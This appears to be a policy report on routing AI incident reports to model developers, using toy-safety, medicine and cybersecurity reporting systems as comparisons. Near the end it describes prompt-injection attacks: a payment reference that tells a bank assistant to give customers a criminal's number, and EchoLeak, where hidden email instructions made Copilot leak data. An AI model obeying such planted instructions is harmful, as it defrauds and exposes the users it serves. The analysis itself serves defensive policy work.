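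It is unclear how much GPT-4o contributed to the problem. OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests that other products might have the same fault. But Kumma had no age setting, and FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, according to Futurism. A better-designed toy might have kept the same model's responses from becoming so extreme.

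### How OpenAI heard about it

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require these companies to "keep minors safe". It said it offers them tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its service for violations.

The report came out on 13 November. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later and confirmed this to PIRG by email, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Larry Wang, FoloToy's chief executive, told CNN that the company had withdrawn all its AI toys and begun a safety audit (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*).

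OpenAI therefore heard about the problem from the testers and the press. Its own monitoring may have flagged some of Kumma's conversations, but there is no sign that OpenAI acted on them before PIRG published. FoloToy could also have reported the problem if it knew of it, and a contract could have required it to do so.

In March 2026, two US senators, Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand, urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate companies that sell AI toys. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), describes the bear's answers but does not name the toy. The senators wanted action on misleading marketing and children's privacy, but did not ask for a system for reporting failures to developers.

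### What OpenAI could and could not do

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can act quickly. OpenAI needed no court order and did not have to prove a defect. By contrast, Takata resisted a nationwide recall of its airbag inflators for about six months after the road safety regulator demanded one.

But suspending FoloToy did not fix GPT-4o, which other companies could still use. OpenAI treated the matter as a customer's breach of its policies and told Mashable that companies licensing its models are solely responsible for what their products produce. A developer that takes this view may respond to a report by removing the customer, without checking whether the model would behave the same way in other toys. The suspension also did not address the match-lighting instructions, which came from Mistral's model.

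It is also unclear whether FoloToy stopped using OpenAI's models. The company resumed sales in late November, after what it called a full week of review. Its website then offered GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as an option for Kumma. Landymore took this as a sign that OpenAI had restored access, but neither company confirmed it. AFP, however, found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

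In December, Wang said that FoloToy's toys ran partly on GPT-5, while OpenAI said the company was still banned, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex and issue Chinese Communist Party talking*. The two accounts still conflicted the following March, when PIRG published another report. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, gives three possible explanations: FoloToy's claim was false, the company had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published. In the last case, the model would not be GPT-5.1, and OpenAI could not switch it off.

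Ars Technica reported that when PIRG tested the Kumma bear again, the earlier problems had gone. FoloToy said it had strengthened its own safeguards, but it had apparently also changed the model, so the new test could not show which change had worked.

OpenAI also had trouble establishing which other toys used its models. In December PIRG found that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny would describe sexual practices at length, much as Kumma had. The bunny's packaging and manual said that it used "ChatGPT". OpenAI told NBC News that Alilo was not a customer, and told Ars Technica that it was investigating whether Alilo was using its service. It also said that Curio was not a customer, although Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If OpenAI had received a complaint about the bunny, its staff might not have known whether their model was involved.

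Developers could find out more when customers sign up. PIRG opened developer accounts with five companies and found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of the customers who say they are making products for children. With such a list, a developer could recognise its model in a complaint that named only the toy. The list would miss customers who lied and those who bought access through another company.

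The Kumma case is a poor guide to what happens to ordinary complaints. PIRG's researchers spent hours with the toy, knew which model it was running and kept transcripts. They published in mid-November, ahead of the Christmas shopping season, and the story made news around the world, which gave OpenAI strong reason to respond quickly. A parent who overheard one odd remark would have none of these advantages, so OpenAI's response to PIRG doesn't show how it would treat an email from that parent. Nobody knows how many similar failures were reported to a toy maker and went no further, because only the publicised ones can be counted.

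### A complaint to SaferProducts.gov

Suppose no one had tested Kumma, and a mother heard it explain to her son how to light a match. She could report the incident to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for toys and most household goods, through SaferProducts.gov. In 2008, Congress required the CPSC to set up this public database.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021), the mother describes the product and the harm, gives an approximate date and names the manufacturer or "private labeler", a company that sells products made by others under its own brand. She also gives her contact details and confirms that the report is accurate. If she wants the report to appear in the database, she must agree to its publication.

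The CPSC must then send the report to the company she named, within five business days where practicable. It removes her name and contact details unless she has agreed to share them, in which case the company may use them only to verify the report. The CPSC publishes the report ten business days after sending it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company can add a public comment. If the CPSC can't identify the manufacturer, it keeps the report for internal use.

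This is close to automatic forwarding, because the CPSC doesn't have to suspect a defect or open an investigation before it sends the complaint on. The mother doesn't need to show that anyone was hurt, because the U.S. Code defines harm to include a risk of injury, illness or death. A toy that teaches a small child to strike matches would surely qualify. The sexual conversations might not, since the regulation requires "bodily harm or risk of bodily harm".

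The report would go to FoloToy. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer is anyone who makes, assembles or imports a consumer product, and FoloToy is the name the mother would know. FoloToy could pass the complaint to the model's developer, but the rules do not require it to.

Whether the developer is also a manufacturer is debatable. The Act's definition of a consumer product includes component parts, and the regulation allows a report to name more than one manufacturer. But the definition refers to "articles", which fits a speaker or a battery better than a model that runs on a server in another country. Even if the developer did qualify, the mother would have to know which model was in the bear and have somewhere to enter it. The Consumer Federation of America (2016) noted that the database had a single field for the manufacturer, importer or private labeler.

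That field already causes problems with ordinary products. The Consumer Federation of America found many reports under Sears, which generally put its own brand on goods that other companies made. It also had to combine five entries to count the reports about General Electric. In the database, 63% of manufacturers had only one report. If a dozen small toy makers used the same faulty model, the database might list a dozen companies with one complaint each, and nothing in the entries would connect them.

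A second field, for the supplier of any AI model, would help if the CPSC also had a duty to send the report to that supplier. Parents could rarely fill it in, but the toy maker could do so when it received the complaint. The CPSC could then forward the report a second time, through a system it already runs. (In the EU, a toy maker's report under the AI Act would go to the toy authority and then to the European Commission, but only if the toy counted as high-risk.)

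As with device reports, a developer could search the public entries for its customers' products, but it would not have a record of the conversation. Toy makers and importers must separately tell the CPSC when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Confidentiality rules cover those reports, so a developer could not rely on finding them.

### Complaints to the FTC

The mother might complain to the FTC instead, especially if she was more worried about the sexual conversations. The FTC deals with unfair and deceptive business practices, so a complaint does not have to involve physical danger. She could argue that FoloToy had sold a children's toy that was not suitable for children.

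The FTC would put her complaint into a database called Consumer Sentinel. Law enforcement agencies across the United States, and some abroad, can search it for patterns and evidence, but companies cannot. The FTC does not resolve individual complaints, and it has no routine for sending them to a product's maker or to the developer of a model inside it. The public mainly sees statistics about broad categories such as identity theft. Anyone who wants to read the complaints has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

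In 2025, the magazine *WIRED* obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about everyday problems, such as trouble cancelling a subscription or poor answers. A handful described serious psychological harm. In one, a mother in Utah said that ChatGPT had advised her son, who was having delusions, to stop taking his prescribed medication.

These complaints are unverified, and 200 in more than two and a half years is a tiny number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so they are no basis for estimating how often ChatGPT harms people. But some contain serious allegations, which are stored with billing disputes in a database that the developer can't search.

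*WIRED* could find them because OpenAI sells ChatGPT under its own name. A user who complains about ChatGPT identifies the developer, even without knowing which version of the model was running. The user can also write to OpenAI directly, and OpenAI can look up the conversation if it still has it. However, some of the people who wrote to the FTC said they had been unable to reach anyone at the company.

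A parent complaining about Kumma would probably have named the bear or its maker, so a search for "ChatGPT" would have missed the complaint unless the parent also mentioned the chatbot. The FTC would have had to ask FoloToy which model the bear used. In December, Wang would have said GPT-5, and OpenAI would have disputed that. Mattel's products could be an easier case because OpenAI has announced a partnership with the company, although Mattel had not yet released an AI toy that December.

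### When the FTC questions a developer

The FTC can also demand information from developers. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require written answers from companies without accusing them of breaking the law.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

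With these powers, the FTC could ask OpenAI for information that no complaint would contain, such as whether the company's monitoring had flagged Kumma's conversations before November 2025, which accounts FoloToy had used, and whether other toy makers had similar problems. By asking, FTC staff would also alert OpenAI to the failure. But they would first have to suspect that Kumma used OpenAI's model, and a parent's complaint would seldom give them a reason to.

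## Medicines: pooling reports by active substance

Many companies can sell the same medicine under different names. Every brand contains the same active substance, the ingredient that produces the effect, so a side effect it causes can turn up in reports about dozens of products. European regulators collect these reports in one database, EudraVigilance, and search it by substance. A company that sells the substance can also read reports about its competitors' versions. This system is closer to what foundation model reporting would require than the systems for devices, banks, cars or toys, although some of its statistical methods would work less well for AI.

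### From the patient to the database

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance for the EU's medicines regulators. Suppose a man takes a generic blood pressure tablet (a copy of an older branded drug) and his skin begins to blister.

1. He or his doctor tells the national medicines authority or the company that sells the tablet. Anyone can report to either, as Bahri (2025) explains in *Pharmacovigilance*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) requires only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and the medicine concerned. Nobody has to prove that the tablet caused the blisters.
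2. The authority or company describes the reaction with a term from MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, and sends the report to EudraVigilance. Companies have 15 days for a serious reaction and 90 days for any other.
3. The system checks the report, confirms receipt and automatically forwards a company's report to the national authority concerned, according to EMA's *EudraVigilance system overview*.
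4. EMA matches the tablet to a dictionary of medicines, which links each product to its active substance. It can do this automatically or by hand.
5. EMA removes duplicates and attaches later reports about the same patient to the original case.

The dictionary makes pooling possible. The man needs to know only the name on the box, because the company has already told EMA what the tablet contains. At the end of 2025, the dictionary had 1,434,187 product entries, including withdrawn products, and EudraVigilance's public website covered 4,525 active substances, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). No regulator has a similar dictionary that links toys to the models inside them.

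### Who looks for patterns

EMA monitors the substances in medicines that have a single EU-wide authorisation. National authorities share the work on most other substances, and 1,695 of those substances each have a lead country. Each of these substances therefore has one authority responsible for looking at it as a whole, however many companies sell it.

The staff work from statistical summaries that list the reactions reported for each substance. In 2025 the system produced 14,555 of these summaries, covering 2,799 substances, at intervals of one, three or six months. When a pattern looks suspicious, someone reads the individual cases and checks whether the reaction is already in the package leaflet. If the evidence justifies a closer look, a national authority or EMA has 30 days to confirm the signal and pass it to an expert committee.

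Most patterns do not get that far. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. The committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from EMA and 27 from national authorities. It recommended new warnings or advice in the product information for 26, found routine monitoring sufficient for 12, and was still working on 21 at the end of the year. If regulators had funding for staff to sort AI incident reports in this way, they would discard most false leads before passing reports to developers. That would partly answer the complaint that developers would receive too many irrelevant reports.

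One of the 2025 signals concerned clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that several companies sell. Doctors already knew that it can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, and the committee reviewed new evidence about that risk. The review led to updated product information and a letter to health professionals. Such a signal often applies to every product with the same substance, as EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) points out, but it may also concern a single brand, strength or formulation, so the assessors have to work out which products are affected.

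### What companies can read

Before November 2017, national authorities sent reports directly to the companies concerned. Companies now download them from EudraVigilance, for any active substance in a medicine they may sell in the European Economic Area. If blistering appeared in reports about three brands of the blood pressure tablet, the maker of a fourth could learn of it before any of its own customers fell ill.

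A company can see everything in the reports it sent, but only a restricted set of data from other companies' reports. That set can include the description of what happened if the company signs a confidentiality undertaking and needs the information for its safety duties. Medicines regulators in Europe see every field, and the public sees much less. A reporting system for AI incidents could use similar levels of access to protect patients' privacy and product makers' business secrets.

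Since August 2025, every company with a medicine on the European market has also had to monitor EudraVigilance alongside its other sources of safety data, as EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains. A stricter trial, which began in 2018, required companies selling certain substances to search the database and notify regulators of any new signal they validated. By the end of 2025 the regulators had received 61 separate notifications, of which they considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. The Commission then dropped the duty to notify.

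The trial is a reason not to rely on companies alone to search the reports, but it does not prove that access was useless. Companies could also act on a signal by updating their product information or describing it in a periodic safety report, and regulators may have spotted many of the same patterns first.

The European system, unlike the AI proposal, gives a company access to reports because it sells the finished product. A chemical manufacturer that only supplies the active substance to other companies has no such right, so the reports reach rival sellers but not necessarily their supplier. An exact copy for AI would let the makers of 20 clinical assistants read about one another's failures but leave out the developer of the model they share. Giving the developer access to reports about its own models, on the same confidentiality terms, would be an easy fix. A frontier AI authority could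 have full access, as medicines regulators do.

The United States has a similar database for drugs, long known as the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, which also lets users search by active ingredient. The FDA therefore already pools drug reports by a shared component, but its form for medical devices has no field for a shared AI model.

### The reporting ratio

EudraVigilance received almost 1.8 million reports about marketed medicines in 2025, too many to read in full, so analysts use statistics to decide which ones to read first. They usually don't know how many people took a drug without any problem, so they compare the reports about that drug with the reports about other drugs. If 20% of the reports about one drug mention blistering, compared with 5% for all other drugs, the drug deserves attention.

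Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, turned this comparison into a simple screening test:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

- a is the number of reports of the reaction in question for the drug in question.
- b is the number of reports of all other reactions for that drug.
- c is the number of reports of the reaction for all other drugs.
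- d is the number of reports of all other reactions for all other drugs.

A ratio of 1 means that the reaction makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for the rest. The common screening rule, which comes from the same paper, requires at least three cases of the reaction with the drug, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts differ from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in 20.

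Evans and colleagues tried the rule on 15 new drugs in Britain's Yellow Card database, and it flagged 481 combinations. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% needed further evaluation. The calculation takes almost no time, but someone then had to separate the roughly 80 combinations that needed evaluation from the other 400.

EudraVigilance uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which is (a/b) / (c/d). A common rule for it, described in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The choice of ratio matters less than where analysts set the threshold, according to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A low threshold produces too many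 false leads to investigate, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real side effects.

### Twenty products with one model

Suppose 20 clinical assistants from different makers use the same foundation model. A regulator's database holds 10 reports about each assistant, two of which describe a wrong dose. It also holds 6,000 reports about all other AI products, 300 of which describe a wrong dose.

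Each assistant fails the screening rule because it has only two cases. Its ratio is about 3.7, but with so few reports that could easily be chance, and an analyst would have no reason to single it out from hundreds of other products with two complaints. If every report included the model's name, the analyst could combine the reports for all 20 products.

| | Wrong doses | Other problems | Total |
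|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assistants with the shared model | 40 (a) | 160 (b) | 200 |
| All other products | 300 (c) | 5,700 (d) | 6,000 |

Wrong doses make up 40/200, or 20%, of the reports about the shared model and 300/6,000, or 5%, of the rest. The ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4.0. The chi-squared value is about 84, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The odds ratio is 4.75, with a confidence interval from about 3.3 to 6.8, which easily meets the threshold for that measure.

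The reports would meet the rule even if only two of the 20 makers named the model. The regulator would then have four wrong doses among 20 reports, giving a ratio of about 3.7 and a chi-squared value of about 8, with the other 18 assistants still counted among the unrelated products. Model identifiers could therefore be useful even if only some makers supplied them, at least for a fault this common.

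The 40 cases would not prove that the model was at fault. EMA's *Signal management* stresses that a signal only justifies an investigation. The analyst would also need to count the cases for each product, because the pooled total would be the same if one badly designed assistant had produced nearly all the wrong doses. Here the cases are spread evenly across 20 makers, which suggests a cause that their products share. EudraVigilance allows both counts because it records the product as well as the substance.

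### Where AI models differ from medicines

The comparison group could easily mislead the analyst in this example. A toy or a loan-scoring system never suggests an antibiotic dose, so any model popular in hospitals will have an unusually high share of wrong-dose reports. Suppose all 300 wrong doses in the comparison group came from 1,500 reports about other clinical products. Wrong doses would then make up 20% of reports about those products, the same share as for the shared model. Compared with those products alone, the shared model's ratio would fall from 4.0 to 1.0, because the apparent signal reflected where companies use the model.

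Medicines have the same problem, because people who take a heart drug often have heart attacks anyway. Analysts can reduce it by comparing reports within similar groups. EMA found that in large databases, analysing subgroups such as age groups or regions separately worked better than a single calculation, but it warns that small databases may not benefit. For AI, an analyst could compare clinical assistants only with other clinical assistants. This would require a record of what each product does, and a new database might have too few reports to divide this way.

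The ratio cannot show how often a model gives a wrong dose, because 40 reports could come from 40,000 prescriptions or 40 million. This missing count of uses is less of a problem for AI than for medicines. A developer that runs a model on its own servers counts requests to bill for them, and product makers could count the doses their assistants draft. If the 20 assistants had drafted four million doses, the 40 reports would amount to one per 100,000 doses. The true error rate would be higher by an unknown amount, because many errors go unreported. If product makers download a model and run it themselves, a reliable count would have to come from them.

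Publicity can create a false signal. Suppose the model has no special fault, and its products have 10 wrong doses among 200 reports, the same 5% as other models' products. A newspaper then runs a story about one of the assistants, and 30 more users report wrong doses that they would otherwise have ignored. Wrong doses now make up 40 of 230 reports, and the ratio rises from 1.0 to about 3.5. General publicity distorts the ratio less. If a story about the developer doubled every kind of report in the earlier example, there would be 80 wrong doses among 400 reports and the ratio would still be 4.0.

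Complaints can also hide a real fault. If the 20 assistants had attracted another 400 reports about slow responses, the 40 wrong-dose reports would be 6.7% of the total and the ratio would drop to 1.3. A regulator could avoid this by leaving out reports that involve no harm or risk of harm. To limit the effect of publicity, it could compare reports about events that happened before the story with reports about later events, and read the individual cases. This would reduce the effect but not remove it, because a story can also make people reinterpret what they saw months earlier.

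Duplicates matter most when there are few cases. The hospital, the product maker and the child's parents could all report the same overdose to the regulator, and an analyst who counted it three times would have enough cases to meet the minimum. For medicines, EMA matches and merges reports, and EU law requires companies to have processes to avoid sending duplicates. EMA also searches selected medical journals so that ten companies selling the same substance do not each submit the same published case. That service created more than 58,000 case reports in its first ten years. According to EMA, regulators have suggested that makers of generic medicines could form groups to report together. An AI regulator could copy most of this. Matching would be easier if the hospital passed a case number on to the product maker.

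### Versions and instructions

An active substance normally has a fixed chemical structure, while a developer may update a model several times a year. If the wrong doses began with the March version, the problem would be clearer in a count of reports for that version alone than in one that combined every version since the previous summer.

Biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, come from living sources, and small differences between batches can affect their safety. For these medicines, *Reporting ADRs related to MP of biological origin*, guidance from the Czech regulator SUKL, calls for efforts to find out the exact brand and batch number. The report must mention those efforts even if they fail. The maker of an AI product could do the same for the model version, and analysts could then count reports both by version and for the model as a whole.

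Counting by version requires more reports. If the 40 wrong doses were spread evenly over four versions, each version would have 10 cases among 50 reports and would still meet the rule. If they were spread over 20 versions, each would again have only two cases. The analyst might then have to combine versions that the developer describes as closely related, and trust that description.

AI incidents would also need faster monitoring than medicines do. A month between statistical summaries and another month to confirm a signal is reasonable for a drug that will be on sale for decades, but by then an AI developer might have withdrawn the faulty version or carried the fault into its replacement. Regulators already monitor more often during large vaccination campaigns, and an automated weekly search would not be difficult, but people would still have to read the cases.

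Product makers' instructions cause a different kind of dilution. The model might triple a dose only when an assistant retrieves a certain style of reference table. Suppose five of the 20 assistants do this and have two wrong doses each, while the other 15 have seven between them, close to the ordinary rate. The pooled count is 17 out of 200, or 8.5%, and the ratio is 1.7. This result would not meet the rule that Evans and colleagues used. The odds ratio would narrowly pass its own test, because the lower bound of its confidence interval is about 1.06. EMA warns that stricter thresholds may miss side effects that raise a patient's risk only modestly. They may also miss a fault that affects only some products.

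Once analysts suspect the model, the effect of instructions is easier to study than its equivalent in medicine. Doctors sometimes learn whether a drug caused a reaction by seeing what happens when the patient stops taking it and starts again, which can be dangerous. An engineer with the original inputs could safely rerun the same case with and without each maker's instructions, so the statistics only have to identify a model worth testing.

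### Describing the failure

Pooling reports from different fields would require a shared vocabulary as well as a model identifier. EudraVigilance works partly because a doctor in Portugal and a company in Finland use the same terms for a skin reaction. AI incident reports have no equivalent vocabulary. If one model misreads a daily dose in a hospital and an overdraft limit at a bank, the health regulator might record a "medication error" and the financial supervisor "incorrect account information", so a search for either term would miss the other case.

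MedDRA arranges its terms in levels, from broad groups of disorders to specific descriptions. EMA found that the second most detailed level worked well for screening, and it also lets analysts combine terms that a doctor could not reliably tell apart. A vocabulary for AI incidents could have terms for both the harm and the model's mistake. The hospital and the bank would then choose different terms for the harm but could use the same one for misreading a figure. They would often have to guess at the mistake, since the cause may be unclear when they report.

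Even with better descriptions, the ratio also can't reveal a fault that all models share, because it compares one model with the rest. If every developer's model tripled doses equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1. Models could share a fault like this if their developers trained them on similar data.

EMA partly addresses the problem of side effects that statistics might miss by keeping a list of medical events that are serious and often caused by medicines. Its staff pay special attention to reports of these events, whatever the ratio. Regulators could draw up a similar list for AI, with events such as a fatal overdose or a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm. Someone would then read every report of such an event, even if there were no others like it, and ask which model was involved.

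## Software components: a legal duty to tell the supplier

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a security flaw in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. European reports about a medicine, by comparison, reach rival sellers but not necessarily the company that supplied the active substance. The Act also comes closer than any of the rules for devices, banks, cars or toys to making a product maker tell a model's developer about a fault. But it deals with flaws that attackers can exploit, and the duty may not extend to a model that runs on its developer's servers.

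### What the manufacturer must do

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", roughly any hardware or software that connects to a device or network. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains it, including the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product and share any fix it has written for the component. Breaches of Article 13 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

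A manufacturer therefore remains responsible for a problem after reporting it. The Act shows that a law can require manufacturers to report problems to a supplier without shifting responsibility to the supplier.

The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 limits the duty to the version of the component that the manufacturer uses. The flaw must be in the component itself, not in how the manufacturer combined it with other code. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the final guidance, published that July, adds that a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. Neither the draft nor the final guidance is legally binding.

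The line between a component and its integration would be hard to draw for AI. When a clinical assistant triples a dose, the cause may be the model, the product maker's instructions or an ambiguous reference table, and the product maker often cannot tell which. The Commission's guidance encourages manufacturers to tell the maintainer when integration reveals unexpected behaviour in a component. For foundation models, this voluntary reporting might matter more than the legal duty.

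The Act doesn't cover medical devices or cars because other EU laws cover their security. It does cover connected toys and banks' phone apps, but generally not a bank assistant that customers reach only through a web browser.

### The separate duty to tell the authorities

Article 14 requires manufacturers to report some security problems to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). This duty is already in force.

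| | Telling the supplier (Article 13(6)) | Telling the authorities (Article 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 11 December 2027 | 11 September 2026 |
| What to report | Any vulnerability in a component | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| Deadline | None stated | First warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, final report later |
| Products sold before 11 December 2027 | Only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date | Yes |

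A flaw in a component can trigger either duty or both. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must check whether the faulty code is in its product, whether an attacker can reach it there, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. If nobody is, the manufacturer need not tell the authorities, but it may still have to tell the maintainer.

The manufacturer's time limit for reporting can start with a customer's complaint or a media report, as well as with its own discovery of the problem, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out.

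Article 15 of the Act also lets anyone report a security problem voluntarily. If the report concerns a severe incident or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, the CSIRT must inform the product's manufacturer without undue delay. A component sold separately counts as a product, so that manufacturer could be the component's supplier. However, Article 15 does not apply until December 2027. ENISA's reporting platform opened for mandatory reports only, with no date for voluntary ones, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act.

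### Component lists, flaw numbers and private warnings

A manufacturer can report a flaw to the right supplier only if it knows what its product contains. The Act therefore requires a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in each product. Standard formats for these lists can already include AI models. National authorities may collect the lists for a whole category of products to study which components the EU depends on. In principle, such a study could show how many toys rely on the same AI model. However, the authorities may share the results among themselves only in anonymised, aggregated form.

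The second tool is a shared identifier for each flaw. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has assigned numbers to publicly known flaws, with a description of the affected software and versions. Two companies that find the same number in their records know they have the same flaw, even if their products have nothing else in common. AI incident reports have no equivalent identifier.

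The third is coordinated disclosure. Because early publication would help attackers, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and gives it time to prepare a fix, often about 90 days, before publishing the details. The Act requires manufacturers to have a policy for this, and a CSIRT may delay circulating a report while the parties are working on a fix.

Secrecy suits some AI failures much better than others, so a reporting system for AI would have to separate them early. It is sensible to keep a phrase secret for a few weeks if it makes a model reveal private data, because attackers could use it. When a model triples antibiotic doses, there is no attacker to hide the error from, and doctors need a warning at once.

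### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free software library that Java programs use to record events, such as failed logins. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit. In 2013 they added a feature that let the library look up information at an address in the text it was recording. Hardly anyone saw that attackers could use this feature to run their own code. An attacker could type a specially written address into a login box or a game's chat window, and when the program recorded the text, Log4j could fetch and run the code.

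- 24 November 2021: Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw privately to Apache.
- 26 November: The CVE programme reserved the number CVE-2021-44228 for it.
- 1 December: Attackers were already using the flaw, according to records that the internet company Cloudflare later checked.
- 9 December: Working attack code appeared in public, and the flaw became known as Log4Shell.
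- 10 December: Apache announced a corrected version, 2.15.0.
- 28 December: By this date Apache had released three more versions, because the first fix was incomplete and researchers had found related flaws.

The maintainers thus knew about the flaw 15 days before the public did. Getting the news to everyone who used the library proved much harder. On 19 December Google's researchers counted more than 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java software. These made up about 4% of the collection, and only a quarter of them had a corrected version.

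Many of these packages used Log4j indirectly, through a chain of other components, so each supplier had to wait for the one before it. The Cyber Resilience Act only requires a bill of materials to cover a product's "top-level" components, and a list that stopped there would have missed Log4j in many products. Similarly, a toy maker that buys a ready-made chat service might list the service and never learn which AI model it uses.

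One US federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated it. In July 2022 the board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer.

Chinese media reported that the country's industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw, although it had told the people who could fix the software. With AI incidents, the usual mistake is to tell the authority but not the developers who could fix the model.

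### Is a hosted model a component?

The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an information system. A model that a toy maker downloads and installs in a toy seems to fit this definition. A lawyer could object, however, that the Act defines software as computer code and that a model's weights are numbers.

Retraining a model may end the duty to report to its developer. Manufacturers need not report upstream once they have made their own copy of an open-source component and stopped relying on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. By analogy, a toy maker that retrained a downloaded model and never took another release would not have to report, but one that retrained each new release would, because it would still depend on the developer.

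However, most manufacturers access a model over the internet, and the Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed to order. It therefore does not cover a general-purpose model that thousands of companies rent.

In an example from the European Commission's draft guidance, a bank adds a customer-support chat that another company wrote and runs to its app. The chat is not part of the bank's product, but the Commission wants the bank to treat it like a third-party component. The bank should assess the risks, build safeguards into the app and check the supplier's security. SCHUTZWERK says the final guidance takes the same approach to outside storage services. A foundation model behind a bank's assistant looks much like the support chat.

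It is less clear that "like a component" brings in the duty to report upstream. The Commission's passage on hosted services mentions the Article 13(5) duty to check suppliers but not the Article 13(6) duty to report. Article 13(6) also refers to a component "integrated in the product", and a bank facing a fine could argue that its app contains only a connection to the model. The narrower reading seems safer until the Commission says otherwise, although reporting arguably should follow, since a flaw in a rented model is as dangerous as one in a downloaded model. The Commission could address this in later guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act and DORA. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) mentions such guidance as a possibility.

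The Commission suggests that manufacturers use their contracts with hosted services to get assurances about how the supplier handles vulnerabilities, and encourages them to make sure that suppliers announce changes. A bank could use the same kind of contract to set up a channel for its own reports.

### Is a wrong answer a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". Two failures of the same bank assistant show what this definition leaves out.

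The first is the familiar wrong balance, in which the assistant counts a customer's overdraft limit as her own money. No attacker is involved. In the second, a criminal sends the customer one cent with a payment reference that tells the assistant to warn her of fraud and give her the criminal's phone number. The assistant reads the reference while summarising her transactions and follows the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

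The second failure is a vulnerability. The first probably isn't, although it may cost more customers more money. EU law does define "cyber threat" broadly enough to include accidental events, so there is an argument for counting the wrong balance too. But the Act describes an exploitable vulnerability as one that "an adversary" could use, which fits badly with an ordinary customer asking an ordinary question. The wrong dose and the toy's advice on lighting matches would face the same difficulty. (Separate reporting systems for AI flaws, such as FLARE-AI, do not depend on the Act's definition.)

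The wrong balance might still qualify as a severe incident, because it arguably affects the integrity of important data. The bank would then report it to the authorities but would have no duty to tell the supplier, because that duty covers only vulnerabilities.

Even for prompt injection, the duty may produce fewer reports than expected. Every developer already knows that language models can treat text they are reading as instructions, so a bank could say it has nothing to report. The developer could still learn a lot from the particular wording that got past its defences.

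The CVE system has already handled a flaw of this kind. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, in its Copilot assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But the CVE entry names Copilot and not the model inside it, so another company using the same model could not have learned from the entry that it should check its own product.

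### Faults that appear only sometimes

Log4Shell was easy to demonstrate because sending the right text to a vulnerable program consistently produced the same result. Engineers could also find the responsible lines of code. A language model, however, may answer the same input correctly 199 times and wrongly the next time.

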